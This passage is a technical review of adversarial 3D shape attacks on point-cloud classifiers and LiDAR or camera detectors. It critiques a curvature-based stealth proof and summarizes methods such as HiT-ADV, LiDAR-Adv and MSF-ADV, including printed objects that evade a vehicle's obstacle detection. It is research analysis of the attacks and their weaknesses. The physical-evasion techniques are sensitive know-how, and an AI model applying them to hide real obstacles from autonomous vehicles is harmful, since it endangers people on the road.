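Gauss's theorem works only from lengths to curvature. As Tumarkin (2017) points out in *The Theorema Egregium of Gauss*, a map that preserves curvature need not preserve lengths. The usual example is a funnel and a spiral ramp:

funnel: ( u cos v, u sin v, ln u )

ramp: ( u cos v, u sin v, v )

On both surfaces, u is a point's distance from a vertical axis and v is its angle around that axis. The funnel's height depends only on u and the ramp's only on v. If each point of the funnel is matched with the ramp point that has the same u and v, both have the curvature

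K = −1 / (1 + u²)²

The curvature difference is zero everywhere. Lengths are another matter. For a small step that changes u by du and v by dv,

funnel: length² = (1 + 1/u²) du² + u² dv²

ramp: length² = du² + (1 + u²) dv²

At u = 1, going from the funnel to the ramp shortens a step away from the axis by a factor of √2 (29%) and lengthens a step around the axis by the same factor (41%). At u = 0.1 the factor is about 10. Together the two changes leave area unchanged, so a penalty on changes in area would not detect them either.

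UC Irvine's *Math 162B* assigns this pair as homework to show that the converse of Gauss's theorem is false, and Georgia Tech's *Math 4441 Homework 6* uses it to suggest that curvature can't detect isometries.

Stretching a flat panel to twice its length doubles every distance along that length but leaves its curvature at zero.

The same method works on a closed solid. Suppose an attacker keeps the triangles near two opposite ends of the 10 cm box unchanged and stretches the band between them until the box is 20 cm long. The sum of the angles around each vertex and the areas around the eight corners stay the same, so the curvature loss is zero, even though lines along the band have more than doubled in length.

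### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof in the appendix describes each surface by geodesic polar coordinates. It picks a centre point and locates every nearby point by ρ, its distance from the centre along the surface, and θ, the direction in which the shortest path sets out. In these coordinates,

length² = dρ² + G dθ²

Here √G measures how quickly neighbouring paths from the centre spread apart. On a flat sheet √G equals ρ. On a ball the paths spread more slowly, and on a saddle they spread faster. Curvature controls this through the equation

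(√G)″ + K √G = 0

where the two dashes mean the second derivative with respect to ρ. This much is standard. Miao and colleagues then go on as follows:

1. They solve the equation as if K were a fixed number. For positive K, this gives G = sin²(√K ρ) / K.
2. They keep the first two terms of the series for this expression, G ≈ ρ² − Kρ⁴/3.
3. They subtract the matching expression for the second surface. Since the curvatures differ by less than ε, the values of G differ by less than ερ⁴/3.
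4. They conclude that matching small steps have nearly the same length, and so do matching curves.

Solving the equation this way is right only if K stays constant along each path, which it doesn't on the funnel or on most objects, so the proof in effect covers only surfaces of constant curvature. Minding proved that two surfaces with the same constant curvature are locally isometric, as Palmer (2024) recalls in *Nonisometric surfaces with Equal Curvatures*. But his theorem guarantees only that some local map between them preserves lengths. Such a map exists between a flat panel and its stretched copy, which is also flat, but the stretch itself changes lengths.

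The constant-curvature assumption can be relaxed. If K varies but differs by at most ε between the two surfaces at matching values of ρ and θ, lengths near the centre differ by a proportion of at most about ερ²/6. On a patch of radius 2 cm, a curvature change of 0.04 per cm², enough to turn a flat sheet into part of a sphere of radius 5 cm, would change lengths by less than 3%.

The subtraction in step 3 is a more serious problem, because it uses the same dρ and dθ for both surfaces. That assumes the map sends each point to a point at the same distance and in the same direction from the new centre. Preserving those distances is a large part of what the theorem is supposed to prove. Theorem 1 covers every diffeomorphism, and most of them don't preserve distance and direction in this way. For example, when the panel doubles in length, a point 3 cm along it from the centre ends up 6 cm away.

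The attack also does nothing to satisfy the assumption, because it compares the curvature at each vertex before and after the move, wherever the vertex ends up.

### A constant that can be anything

The definition of ε-isometric may avoid this problem, because it allows lengths to change by a proportion nε without specifying what n may depend on.

If n can be chosen after seeing the map, the definition excludes almost nothing. Take ε = 0.01 and the panel stretched to twice its length. With n = 101, the definition requires each new length to be between −0.01 and 2.01 times the old one, so the panel passes. On any closed object, a smooth map has some largest stretch factor, so a large enough n always exists. The theorem is then true of closed objects, but it would be just as true if the curvatures were completely different. (For the whole funnel it fails even on this reading, because the stretch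 factor grows without limit towards the axis.)

If n has to be fixed first, the theorem is false. The funnel and the ramp have exactly equal curvature, so ε can be arbitrarily small. The allowed change nε then shrinks towards zero, but the lengths at u = 1 still differ by a factor of √2.

The appendix doesn't make clear which reading Miao and colleagues intended. In it, n first appears as the number of equal small steps in a curve, and the final inequality replaces the constant with an expression that varies with position and direction.

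### What the curvature loss leaves free

ε-ISO's measured results don't depend on Theorem 1, so they still stand. But Miao and colleagues used the theorem to explain why Gaussian curvature gave better-looking objects than mean curvature, and that explanation no longer works. The two curvatures have different units, so part of the difference in appearance could come from how heavily the attack weighted each one. The paper doesn't say whether they retuned the weight for each curvature.

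Counting conditions shows how much the two goals differ. A closed triangle mesh without handles, with V vertices, has 3V coordinates and 3V − 6 edges. The 10 cm box with 2,000 triangles has 1,002 vertices, so it has 3,006 coordinates and 3,000 edges. Fixing every edge length leaves six degrees of freedom, three for shifting the whole box and three for turning it. Herman Gluck proved in 1975 that almost every mesh of this kind is rigid in this sense.

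Matching the curvature at every vertex imposes only 1,002 conditions. After subtracting the six rigid motions, that generally leaves at least 2V − 6 degrees of freedom, or 1,998 for the box. An attacker who keeps all the curvatures therefore has about 2,000 independent ways to change the shape, whereas keeping all the lengths allows almost no change.

Miao and colleagues convert their objects to closed meshes before attacking them, so the count applies to their experiments. An object with a handle, like a mug, has even more edges per vertex and is usually at least as constrained.

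A useful attack on a closed mesh therefore has to stretch the surface a little. A small stretch allows a much larger displacement, because raising a vertex out of a flat face barely lengthens its edges at first. If the edges are 8 mm long and may grow by 2%, one vertex can rise 1.6 mm while its neighbours stay fixed. Raising vertices this much across a face would make the box visibly lumpy, so even a true limit on stretching has to be combined with a smoothness loss.

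The curvature loss needs more than that, because it leaves about 2,000 degrees of freedom, which allow sharp folds and uneven sliding of vertices along a face. The Laplacian and edge losses discourage many of these changes but do little against gradual stretching, which keeps each vertex near the average of its neighbours and barely changes the angles between triangles. In practice, ε-ISO's objects stayed close to the originals by Chamfer distance, probably because the search starts from the original shape and there is little pressure to keep moving vertices once the classifier gives the target label.

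Miao and colleagues considered it intractable to optimise directly for ε-isometry, but this seems too pessimistic for a mesh. If an affine map takes each old triangle to its new one, the three edge lengths determine every length inside it. The attack could compare 3,000 edge lengths at each step, which is no harder than computing 1,002 curvatures. The paper also reports no edge lengths for the finished objects, so readers can't tell how much the surfaces stretched.

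### Isometric but plainly different

Even if a better loss preserved every length, the object could still look quite different. A sheet of card 30 cm wide rolls into a tube about 9.5 cm across without stretching, yet the two are easy to tell apart. An isometry preserves distances along a surface, but people see the surface's outline and shading, which depend on its shape in space.

Closed solids are stiffer than paper, but they don't escape the problem. Suppose the mesh of the box has edges along the three lines that cut off one corner, 3 cm from the tip. If the attacker pushes that corner inwards until it is a mirror image of itself, its tip moves about 3.5 cm. Every triangle keeps its size and shape, so all the lengths and curvatures stay the same. The box now has a large dent. (The count above isn't wrong, because it concerns gradual movement, and the corner can't get from one position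 to the other without some stretching on the way.)

Stealth doesn't require preserving surface distances either. Fine grooves 0.05 mm deep with sides at 45° would lengthen every line across them by 41%, but from a metre away the box might just look matt. Enlarging the whole box by 3% would change every length, but hardly anyone would notice without the original beside it.

Isometry is a better standard for objects that normally bend than for rigid ones. Lifting an arm changes a person's shape a lot but stretches the skin only a little, and the result looks natural, whereas a chair seat that bends looks broken even if it doesn't stretch.

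### Turning the whole object

"Isometric" has a second meaning in this literature. *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2020) uses it for transformations of space that preserve the straight-line distance between every two points. These are shifts, rotations and reflections of the whole object. Rolling a sheet into a tube doesn't qualify, because it brings opposite edges together.

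Their black-box attack looks for a rotation that makes the classifier mislabel the object. It divides the possible angles into blocks and counts the successes and failures in each. Before each rotation, it draws a random number for every block and picks an angle from the block with the highest number. Higher numbers are more likely for blocks where rotations have worked before, but the draws vary widely for blocks with few attempts, so those blocks still get tried sometimes. This method, called Thompson sampling, fooled every classifier tested in more than 95% of attacks on ModelNet40, with at most ten rotations per object.

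A white-box version starts from such a rotation and adds a slight stretch or squeeze to the whole object. It limits this by penalising the largest proportional change in any squared length:

penalty = largest value of | ‖Ax‖² / ‖x‖² − 1 | over all directions x

The matrix A transforms the points. Unlike matching curvature, the penalty limits changes in length. Zhao and colleagues report success rates above 98% with the penalty below 0.068, which means that no length changed by more than about 3.5%. When they restricted the rotation to 2.81° in either direction, a range they call imperceptible, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

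Rotating an object is easy and leaves no mark on it, so in one sense it is the stealthiest attack. But it stops working as soon as someone moves the object or the sensor sees it from another angle. Zhao and colleagues suggest that poor sensor calibration in a self-driving car could accidentally have a similar effect. Their result is therefore more useful as a warning about classifiers than as a way to make adversarial objects, because an attacker who prints a vase wants it to be misclassified in any orientation.

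### Allowing only smooth deformations

Another group of attacks limits the deformation itself. *Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations* (Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues, 2020) builds every change from a small set of the surface's natural wave patterns, which are similar to a drum's modes of vibration. The first patterns rise and fall slowly over the whole object, and later ones have progressively shorter waves. The patterns are eigenvectors of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which measures how much a value at one point differs from the values around it.

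The attack uses the first k patterns and chooses three numbers for each, one for every direction in space:

new vertices = old vertices + sum over i from 1 to k of [ pattern i × (aᵢ, bᵢ, cᵢ) ]

With k = 40, the attacker chooses 120 numbers instead of the box's 3,006 coordinates. On the 10 cm box, the shortest of these waves would be roughly 7 cm from crest to crest, so the attacker cannot make a lone spike, even if one would help fool the classifier. Sharp details of the original survive because only the movement has to be smooth.

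The choice of k involves the familiar trade-off between attack success and visible distortion. Mariani and colleagues show a human figure that the classifier still labels correctly when k is 10. With more patterns, the attack succeeds, but the head becomes distorted and the fingers grow longer.

They also penalise changes in distance directly:

penalty = sum over nearby pairs of vertices of ( old distance − new distance )²

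On a mesh, "nearby" means within three edges. Comparing distances at this range would detect the stretched panel, which the curvature loss does not. Rolling the sheet into a tube would barely change the result, because the straight-line distance between points 24 mm apart, or three edges of the box's mesh, shrinks by only 1%. This tolerance for bending is useful for the bodies in the experiments. In one example, a slight deformation that looks like a natural change of pose changes a figure's label from "wide step" to "standing".

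*SAGA* (Stolik, Lang and Avidan, 2022) uses the same kind of patterns, but to fool an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape into a short code and rebuilds it. In one example, the altered input still looks like a sphere, but the network rebuilds it as a cube. The attack varies the first 500 patterns for human faces and the first 2,000 for animals, and penalises changes in the length of each edge.

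Stolik and colleagues tested the rebuilt shapes on PointNet, which classified them as the attacker's target in 99.3% of 5,500 attempts with faces and 67.0% of 1,000 attempts with animals. They had made the task easier by choosing, from each target category, the shape most similar to the original.

They then trained a second network to tell altered inputs from clean ones. It was right 53.7% of the time for faces and 49.8% for animals, compared with 98.6% and 90.9% for an earlier attack designed for point clouds. This is good evidence of stealth against this detector, but weaker evidence that people would miss the changes, because the paper includes only a short picture quiz and no user study.

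Stolik and colleagues also tried a classifier attack by Rampini and colleagues. It changed PointNet's label for 86% of the animals, but only 1.6% still got a wrong label after the shapes passed through the autoencoder.

Broad waves should in principle survive printing and scanning better than fine bumps. But the experiments in *SAGA* all use computer meshes, and Mariani and colleagues' method has no printing or scanning step. *SAGA*'s autoencoder also requires the same vertices, joined in the same way, for every face or animal, which a scan doesn't provide. Someone would first have to fit the standard mesh to the scan, and that fitting could smooth away part of the attack.

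## Hiding deformations in complicated parts of a surface

In their attack, HiT-ADV, Lou and colleagues also deform an object smoothly, but they try to put the sharpest changes where people are least likely to notice them. They assume that a change to a smooth surface stands out more than the same change to an intricate one. On a vase with a plain body and an ornate handle, the sharpest changes would therefore tend to be on the handle.

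### Do people overlook changes in complicated areas?

Lou and colleagues call this premise an intuition. They reason that people know how a smooth area should look but have no firm idea of the exact shape of a complicated one. They didn't test this with observers, and their appendix has no user study.

Research on visual masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see, offers some support for hiding deformations in complicated parts of a surface. According to *A Local Roughness Measure for 3D Meshes*, rough areas of a mesh hide geometric distortion much better than smooth ones. The paper supports its roughness measure with an experiment on observers and uses it to guide watermarking, which also aims to alter a mesh without anyone noticing. For INSA Lyon's *LIRIS 3D Model Masking database*, researchers added noise at three strengths to either the smooth or the rough parts of four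 objects and asked 11 observers to rate the damage.

These experiments don't fully match HiT-ADV. The distortion in the database is noise, whereas HiT-ADV makes smooth bulges and dents, and a fine texture that hides fine noise may not hide a broad bulge. A point cloud also lacks the shading that, as Wen and colleagues point out, helps people judge a surface, so results from meshes probably apply better to a printed object than to a picture of a point cloud.

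Researchers could check HiT-ADV's results without recruiting new observers. *Visual Contrast Sensitivity and Discrimination for 3D Meshes and their Applications* describes a model, based on experiments with people, that predicts whether a local distortion of a mesh will be visible. Lou and colleagues relied on geometric formulas instead.

### Choosing where to deform

HiT-ADV gives every point two scores. One measures how much the point contributes to the correct label. The other measures how much the curvature varies nearby, using the number κ from GeoA3, which is zero on a flat face:

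variation(p) = standard deviation of κ over the nearest neighbours of p

On a ball, κ is about the same everywhere, so the variation is close to zero even though the surface is curved. If half of a point's neighbours have a κ of 0 and the other half have 0.4, the variation is 0.2. The attack rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them.

For a cloud of 1,024 points, it then chooses centres for the deformation as follows:

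1. It picks 100 well-spread points by farthest point sampling and gathers the ten nearest points around each.
2. In each group, it takes the point with the highest total score as a candidate.
3. It keeps the 50 candidates with the highest scores.

Since half of the candidates are kept, the centres can still cover much of the object. Lou and colleagues note that keeping fewer would concentrate the deformation in less noticeable areas, but they give no results for other numbers.

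The variation score also doesn't distinguish intricate areas from plain edges. On the 10 cm box, only points near the edges have any variation, so the attack would tend to deform the box there. But people expect a box to have straight edges, so they might notice a dent in an edge sooner than a shallow one in the middle of a face.

### Spreading each movement

Each centre cᵢ has a displacement δᵢ and a width σᵢ, and the attack adjusts both. A Gaussian kernel determines how strongly the centre affects a point p:

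gᵢ(p) = exp( −‖p − cᵢ‖² / (2σᵢ²) )

The point then moves by a weighted average of all the displacements:

movement of p = sum over i of [ gᵢ(p) × δᵢ ] / sum over i of gᵢ(p)

In a one-dimensional example, the points lie along one edge of the box, and the two centres are at 0 cm and 4 cm, each with a width of 2 cm. The first centre has a displacement of 3 mm upwards, and the second has a displacement of 1 mm downwards.

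| Position | Weight of first centre | Weight of second centre | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.5 mm up |
| 1 cm | 0.88 | 0.32 | 1.9 mm up |
| 2 cm | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.0 mm up |
| 3 cm | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.1 mm up |
| 4 cm | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.5 mm down |
| 8 cm | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 1.0 mm down |

Neighbouring points get similar weights, so they move together and none becomes an outlier. No point can move further than the largest displacement.

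In the last row, the point at 8 cm is 4 cm from the nearest centre, yet it moves by almost the second centre's full displacement because the formula divides by the total weight. Without that division, the point would move by only 0.14 mm, much as the pull of the earlier adversarial sinks fades with distance. HiT-ADV therefore moves smooth areas as well as complicated ones. That may not matter much for stealth, because a face that shifts by 1 mm as a whole keeps its shape, and people are more likely to notice uneven movement.

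### The three penalties

The attack minimises

attack loss + λ × (1.0 × kernel + 1.0 × hiding + 0.1 × Chamfer)

A binary search chooses λ between 0 and 80. The attack is untargeted by default, and its loss keeps falling until some wrong category scores 30 higher than the correct one, twice the KNN attack's margin. A larger margin makes the attack stronger but distorts the object more.

The kernel penalty is ‖δ‖ + ‖a − σ‖, where δ and σ contain the displacements and widths of all the centres. It penalises large displacements and narrow kernels to prevent sudden spikes. The constant a is the largest width allowed, normally 1.5. If the clouds fit a sphere of radius one, a width of 1.5 is 13 cm on the 10 cm box, so a single kernel can cover the whole object. Lou and colleagues found that raising this limit reduced the distortion but made the attack slightly less successful.

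The hiding penalty makes kernels narrower in complicated areas. It is the cosine similarity between the kernel widths and the variation scores at their centres, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For two centres with variation scores of 1 and 0, widths of 1 and 0.2 respectively give a penalty of 0.98, while swapping the widths gives 0.20. The attack can therefore make more abrupt changes around the complicated centre but has to keep the change around the smooth one gradual.

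The Chamfer penalty keeps the altered cloud close to the original.

### Results without defences

In digital tests on ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part, a collection of objects in 16 categories, HiT-ADV succeeded in 100% of untargeted attempts against both PointNet and DGCNN. Lou and colleagues used three measures of stealth. CSD (curvature standard deviation distance) compares the variation scores of the original and altered clouds. The other two use only the altered cloud, with one measuring how evenly its points are spaced and the other how far they are from their neighbours.

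On ModelNet40, HiT-ADV's CSD was 0.47 against PointNet and 0.19 against DGCNN, while the lowest values among the nine other attacks Lou and colleagues ran were 0.95 and 1.02. HiT-ADV was only slightly better on spacing, and three of the other attacks had lower neighbour distances against PointNet, so most of its measured advantage is in CSD.

CSD is built on the premise that changes are harder to notice in complicated parts of a surface. Suppose an attack adds bumps that vary κ by 0.1, independently of the shape already there. On a flat face, the variation score rises from 0 to 0.1. In an area that already scores 0.2, it rises only to about 0.22, so the same bumps count for less than a quarter as much. A low CSD shows that the attack put its changes where the formula gives them less weight, but it doesn't show that people would overlook them.

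Lou and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn, using PointNet and ModelNet40:

| Version | CSD | Uneven spacing | Neighbour distance (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three penalties | 0.4709 | 0.2883 | 0.7447 |
| No kernel penalty | 0.6145 | 0.3542 | 0.8196 |
| No hiding penalty | 0.8828 | 0.2945 | 0.7729 |
| No Chamfer penalty | 0.5020 | 0.3412 | 0.7814 |

Every version succeeded in 100% of attempts, so the penalties did not lower the success rate against an undefended classifier. Without the hiding penalty, CSD almost doubles and comes close to the best rival's 0.95, so most of HiT-ADV's lead on this measure depends on that penalty.

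Lou and colleagues didn't compare their chosen centres with random ones or with centres on smooth areas. Showing observers objects deformed around each kind of centre would have directly tested whether complicated areas hide deformations better.

### Strength that exists only in the file

During the optimisation, Lou and colleagues try to suppress the three effects that don't survive printing and scanning: outliers, movements that leave the shape unchanged, and favourable poses. The attack then has to rely on deforming the object.

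The Gaussian kernels already prevent most outliers. To deal with movements along the surface, Lou and colleagues resample the cloud in every iteration. They first add extra points, then use farthest point sampling to return to the original number. If the attack had crowded points into one patch, this sampling would spread them out again. A bulge in the patch would remain. (Resampling in this way wouldn't remove outliers, since farthest point sampling tends to select points that stick out.)

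For poses, they use MaxOT to search for the rotation, shift and scaling that together weaken the attack most, and then optimise the deformation under them. Suppose an altered chair fools the classifier only when it leans by 10°. The search turns the chair to a less favourable angle, which raises the loss, and the attack has to change the chair's shape to lower it. The penalties compare the original and altered clouds in the same pose, so the rotation doesn't count as distortion.

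This step is particularly important for HiT-ADV because its formula averages displacements. If all 50 displacements were equal, the whole cloud would shift without changing shape. The kernel and Chamfer penalties discourage this but don't rule it out.

Lou and colleagues say these steps strengthen physical attacks with little loss of stealth. They don't report success rates or distortion measurements with and without the steps, so it's impossible to tell how much either step helps.

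### The printed examples

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues rebuilt adversarial clouds as meshes, printed them, scanned the prints and gave the scans to a classifier. They show pictures of each stage along with the resulting wrong labels. They don't report a success rate or say how many objects they printed or how many failed.

The appendix adds no physical results. Lou and colleagues call targeted attacks more meaningful in physical settings there, but acknowledge that they need larger deformations. They show examples of targeted attacks but give no success rate for them. HiT-ADV therefore has weaker physical evidence than Mesh Attack or ε-ISO, despite its perfect digital success rate.

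### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks add different constraints and a few more printed objects, but they do not resolve the main uncertainty about physical stealth. Some still choose less noticeable places to alter. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a cloud into subsets and moves only those that strongly affect the label and have low perceptual saliency.

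*Topo-ADV* instead changes an object's topological features, such as loops and hollows. It finds these in a point cloud using persistent homology, which can be pictured as growing balls around the points. Loops and hollows appear as the balls touch and disappear as the balls fill them. The attack first shortens the range of ball sizes over which the longest-lasting features survive, then lengthens it.

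*Topo-ADV* fooled PointNet in 99.86% of digital attempts on ModelNet40. It still succeeded in 99.19% without its topology and geometry terms, so the topology term adds little to the success rate. Its CSD against PointNet was 1.23, compared with 0.47 for HiT-ADV. Its points were much more evenly spaced, but the figures for the rival attacks are identical to those Lou and colleagues published, so the researchers may not have computed them with the code they used for *Topo-ADV*.

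The attack is also poorly suited to 3D printing. At each step, it discards movement perpendicular to the original surface, so points on a flat face can only slide along it, and resampling undoes that. The *Topo-ADV* paper includes no physical test or user study.

*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* gives some evidence of how people see HiT-ADV's objects. Its attack computes each point as a weighted average of the vertices of a surrounding cage, whose weights add up to one. If a vertex with a weight of 0.3 moves 2 mm, the point moves 0.6 mm in the same direction. The cage has more vertices around dense or strongly curved parts, so this attack also has finer control over complicated areas.

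In the ten-person plausibility study, participants chose the cage-based version 64.0% of the time, HiT-ADV 20.7% and ε-ISO 4.5%. Hiding changes in complicated areas therefore didn't make HiT-ADV the most natural-looking, though it did much better than ε-ISO. The researchers were testing their own attack, and the study didn't measure whether people would notice that an object had been altered.

HiT-ADV's deformations also transferred poorly. Those made to fool PointNet fooled DGCNN in only 11.1% of attempts, compared with 68.6% for the cage-based attack. The cage researchers printed and scanned some of their objects and report that "some samples" fooled PointNet, but they don't give a rate.

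Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, take the opposite approach and move very few points. Their attack, SCP, looks for points that affect the label more when they move together. It starts with the 256 points that have the largest gradients and builds up a group, checking the second derivatives of the attack loss each time it adds a point. It keeps the point if the loss curves upwards, or very nearly so, in every direction in which the group can move. With such a loss, a blend of several movements gives a lower value than the average of the separate movements. (The published definition has this inequality the wrong way round, but the attack needs a lower loss, so the selection rule still makes sense.)

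SCP fooled PointNet in 100% of digital attempts by moving an average of 34 of 1,024 points, and DGCNN by moving an average of 62. Moving two points was enough to fool PointNet 87.8% of the time. But the L2 norm of the movements averaged 0.52 for PointNet, which works out at nearly 8 mm per point on the 10 cm box. Points that move that far off the surface would be visible outliers, and resampling would undo any movement along the surface.

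For a physical test, Tang and colleagues required the chosen points to be close together so that they formed a single region. They printed the altered region as a patch, attached it to a normal print of the object and scanned the result. An attacker could add such a patch to an existing object without reprinting the whole object. They report that the patched objects consistently fooled PointNet, but they don't say how many they tested. They also didn't ask observers about the patch, which might be easier to notice than a smooth change to the whole shape.

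## Objects that fool a vehicle's LiDAR

Most of the shape attacks described so far target classifiers that receive a single object as about 1,024 points. A self-driving car's LiDAR records a whole street, and an object on the road may account for only a few dozen of its points. Attacks on LiDAR, like camouflage for vehicles, usually aim to stop the software from detecting an object.

### What a spinning LiDAR records

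A spinning LiDAR on top of a car sends out laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and times each reflection to work out how far away the surface is. It therefore records points only from the side of an object that faces the car, and an attacker can't choose where on that side they fall. A desktop scanner, by contrast, can build a dense point cloud from several close views of the object.

Many of the experiments below use or simulate the Velodyne HDL-64E. According to Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, it measures at about 2,000 horizontal angles, which puts them 0.18° apart. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, give its vertical spacing as about 0.4°. On a surface that faces the sensor, the gap between neighbouring points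 is

gap = distance × tan( angle between beams )

At 10 m, the points are about 3 cm apart horizontally and 7 cm apart vertically. At 30 m, the gaps grow to 9 cm and 21 cm. Dividing the area of an object's front face by the area between points gives the average number of returns:

| Object | Returns at 10 m | Returns at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm box | about 5 | about 0.5 |
| 75 cm cube | about 260 | about 28 |

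Tripling the distance to an object cuts the number of LiDAR returns from it to a ninth. At 30 m, roughly half of all scans would miss a 10 cm box. The fine bumps of a printed ModelNet40 object would be useless with so few returns, so attackers use larger objects and coarser changes.

### From returns to detected objects

The points go through several steps before the car reacts to them. In the version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, that Cao and colleagues attacked in 2019, the steps are roughly as follows:

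1. The software uses a detailed map to discard points outside the area that matters for driving.
2. It divides the ground into a grid and summarises the points above each square in eight numbers, such as how many there are and how high the highest one is.
3. A neural network estimates whether each square belongs to an obstacle, and of what kind.
4. The software groups promising squares into objects. It drops any group with three points or fewer, or with low average confidence.

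The 10 cm box at 30 m would fail the last step without any attack.

Step 2 causes the same gradient problem for an attacker as triangle edges do in rendering. The number of points in a square stays constant until a point crosses the boundary, then jumps.

### LiDAR-Adv: hiding a box on the road

Cao and colleagues designed LiDAR-Adv to keep a box-like object on the road from being detected. Their simulator takes the beam directions from a real road scan and calculates where each beam first hits the object's altered mesh. When a vertex moves, the points on its triangles slide along their beams, which gives a gradient from each point back to the mesh.

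To get gradients through the counting step, they share each point among the eight nearest cells of a 3D grid. A cell's share is

share = (1 − dx) × (1 − dy) × (1 − dz)

where dx, dy and dz are the distances from the point to the cell's centre, measured in cell widths. If those distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the cell gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the point, and its neighbours get the rest. This share changes smoothly as the point moves.

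Apollo would assign the whole point to the cell. An object optimised with inaccurate counts may fail against the real software, so Cao and colleagues replaced each distance with a steep tanh curve. The curve stays near 0 while the point is inside the cell and rises quickly to 1 at the boundary, so the cell's share in the example becomes almost exactly 1. However, a steeper curve gives weaker gradients away from the boundary, so they blended the two versions to balance accuracy against usable gradients.

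They started from cubes with edges of 50 cm and 75 cm. Two penalties limited the change, one on the distance each vertex moved and one on differences between the movements of neighbouring vertices. In simulation, they tested each size at 45 combinations of position and orientation:

| Attack | 50 cm object | 75 cm object |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv, using gradients | 71% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search, without gradients | 62% | 36% |

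The larger object reflects more beams and was harder to hide with either method. In a smaller test, LiDAR-Adv instead tried to get objects detected under a chosen wrong label and succeeded in 75% of attempts.

For the physical test, the researchers optimised an object over many positions and orientations, printed it and drove past it with an HDL-64E LiDAR on the car. Apollo detected it in none of the 36 scans, but also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18. The difference is large, but the test involved only one adversarial object.

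### An object on the roof that hides the car

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) tried to hide a whole car with an object on its roof. They wanted a single shape that would work on any car in any scene, whereas LiDAR-Adv had used only a few scenes. They chose the roof partly because people often carry furniture or canoes there.

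The shape starts as a sphere with 162 vertices. Each vertex can be up to 0.7 m from the centre in each horizontal direction and 0.5 m vertically, so the object can be up to 1.4 m long, 1.4 m wide and 1 m high. A Laplacian loss keeps the surface smooth.

One of the detectors, PIXOR, records only whether each small cell of space contains a point, which gives the attacker no gradient, so Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It tests 16 meshes at a time on many cars, keeps the best one, and replaces the others by combining pairs of meshes and adding random changes. On a version of PIXOR that does allow gradients, this search worked about as well as a gradient-based attack.

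Tu and colleagues rendered the object into real scans from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and tested it on about 6,500 labelled cars. The success rate was 77% against PIXOR, 81% against the version of PIXOR that allows gradients, 58% against PointPillars and 32% against PointRCNN. Against PointRCNN, the attack hardly ever worked on nearby cars. They suggest this is because PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, and a nearby car has too many points for the attack to suppress them all.

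The detector may still have drawn a box around a car that these results count as "hidden". A detection counts only if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box exceeds 70% of the area they cover together. If the detector draws a box of the right size around a 4 m car but places it 0.8 m too far forward, the shared area is 67% of the combined area and the attack counts as a success. Tu and colleagues also plotted results for looser matches, and the number of detected cars still fell sharply.

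They then tried ordinary objects, moving each vertex by at most 3 cm. These are the success rates against PIXOR:

| Object on the roof | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

An unaltered couch already hid almost a quarter of the cars. The attack could also turn the object freely and shift it by up to 10 cm, so the gains don't come from the 3 cm changes alone.

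The weakness may arise partly because training data seldom includes roof cargo. When Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs, a newly optimised object succeeded only 14% of the time, and ordinary detection was as good as before. They say an attacker could print the mesh, but they didn't make or scan one, so despite the paper's title, all its evidence comes from simulation.

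### Hiding from a camera and a LiDAR together

Many self-driving cars combine camera and LiDAR data, partly so that one sensor can detect what the other misses. Painted patterns barely affect LiDAR, but changing an object's shape affects both sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses shape changes in MSF-ADV, an attack meant to stop a car from detecting an obstacle in its lane. The attack counts as successful only if the camera model and the LiDAR model both fail to detect the object.

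MSF-ADV uses a differentiable renderer for the camera. For the LiDAR, it uses simulated beams and soft cell counts, much as LiDAR-Adv does. The attack lowers the sum of the two models' confidence that an object is there. Each vertex may move by at most 2 cm along each of the three axes, or about 3.5 cm in total. The reported average movement was 3.3 to 3.5 cm, so the attack pushed almost every vertex close to its limit.

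The main tests placed a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car 7 m in front of the vehicle in 100 KITTI scenes. The attack succeeded every time with the cone and the bench, and 91% to 97% of the time with the toy car. Limiting changes to the cone to 1 cm reduced success to 93%, and limiting them to 0.5 cm reduced it to 76%. These changes are small for an object a metre tall.

Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the particular shape of the changes matters. A genetic algorithm hid it in 9%, even though it ran for longer. Similar searches had worked much better for LiDAR-Adv and the rooftop object. Gradients may matter more here because the attack has to fool two models under a tight cap.

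Optimising over many positions with EOT raised the average success rate from about 80% to 96% at distances of 5 to 35 m. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone every time.

In the first of two physical tests, Cao and colleagues printed a 75 cm adversarial cube and drove round it with a LiDAR on the car. An older Apollo model detected the cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain cube. The test used only LiDAR, and they lost access to the car before they could test the camera.

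For the second test, Cao and colleagues printed the altered cone at roughly one-seventh scale, placed it on a paper road and scaled the LiDAR data up to full size. The altered cone evaded both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19. At full scale, these positions would be only 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors. The team chose that area because the system detected the normal cone most reliably there. However, they estimate that a car travelling at 25 mph needs 7 m to brake, so the test doesn't cover the distances at which detecting the cone would prevent a crash at that speed.

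### Redefining the problem

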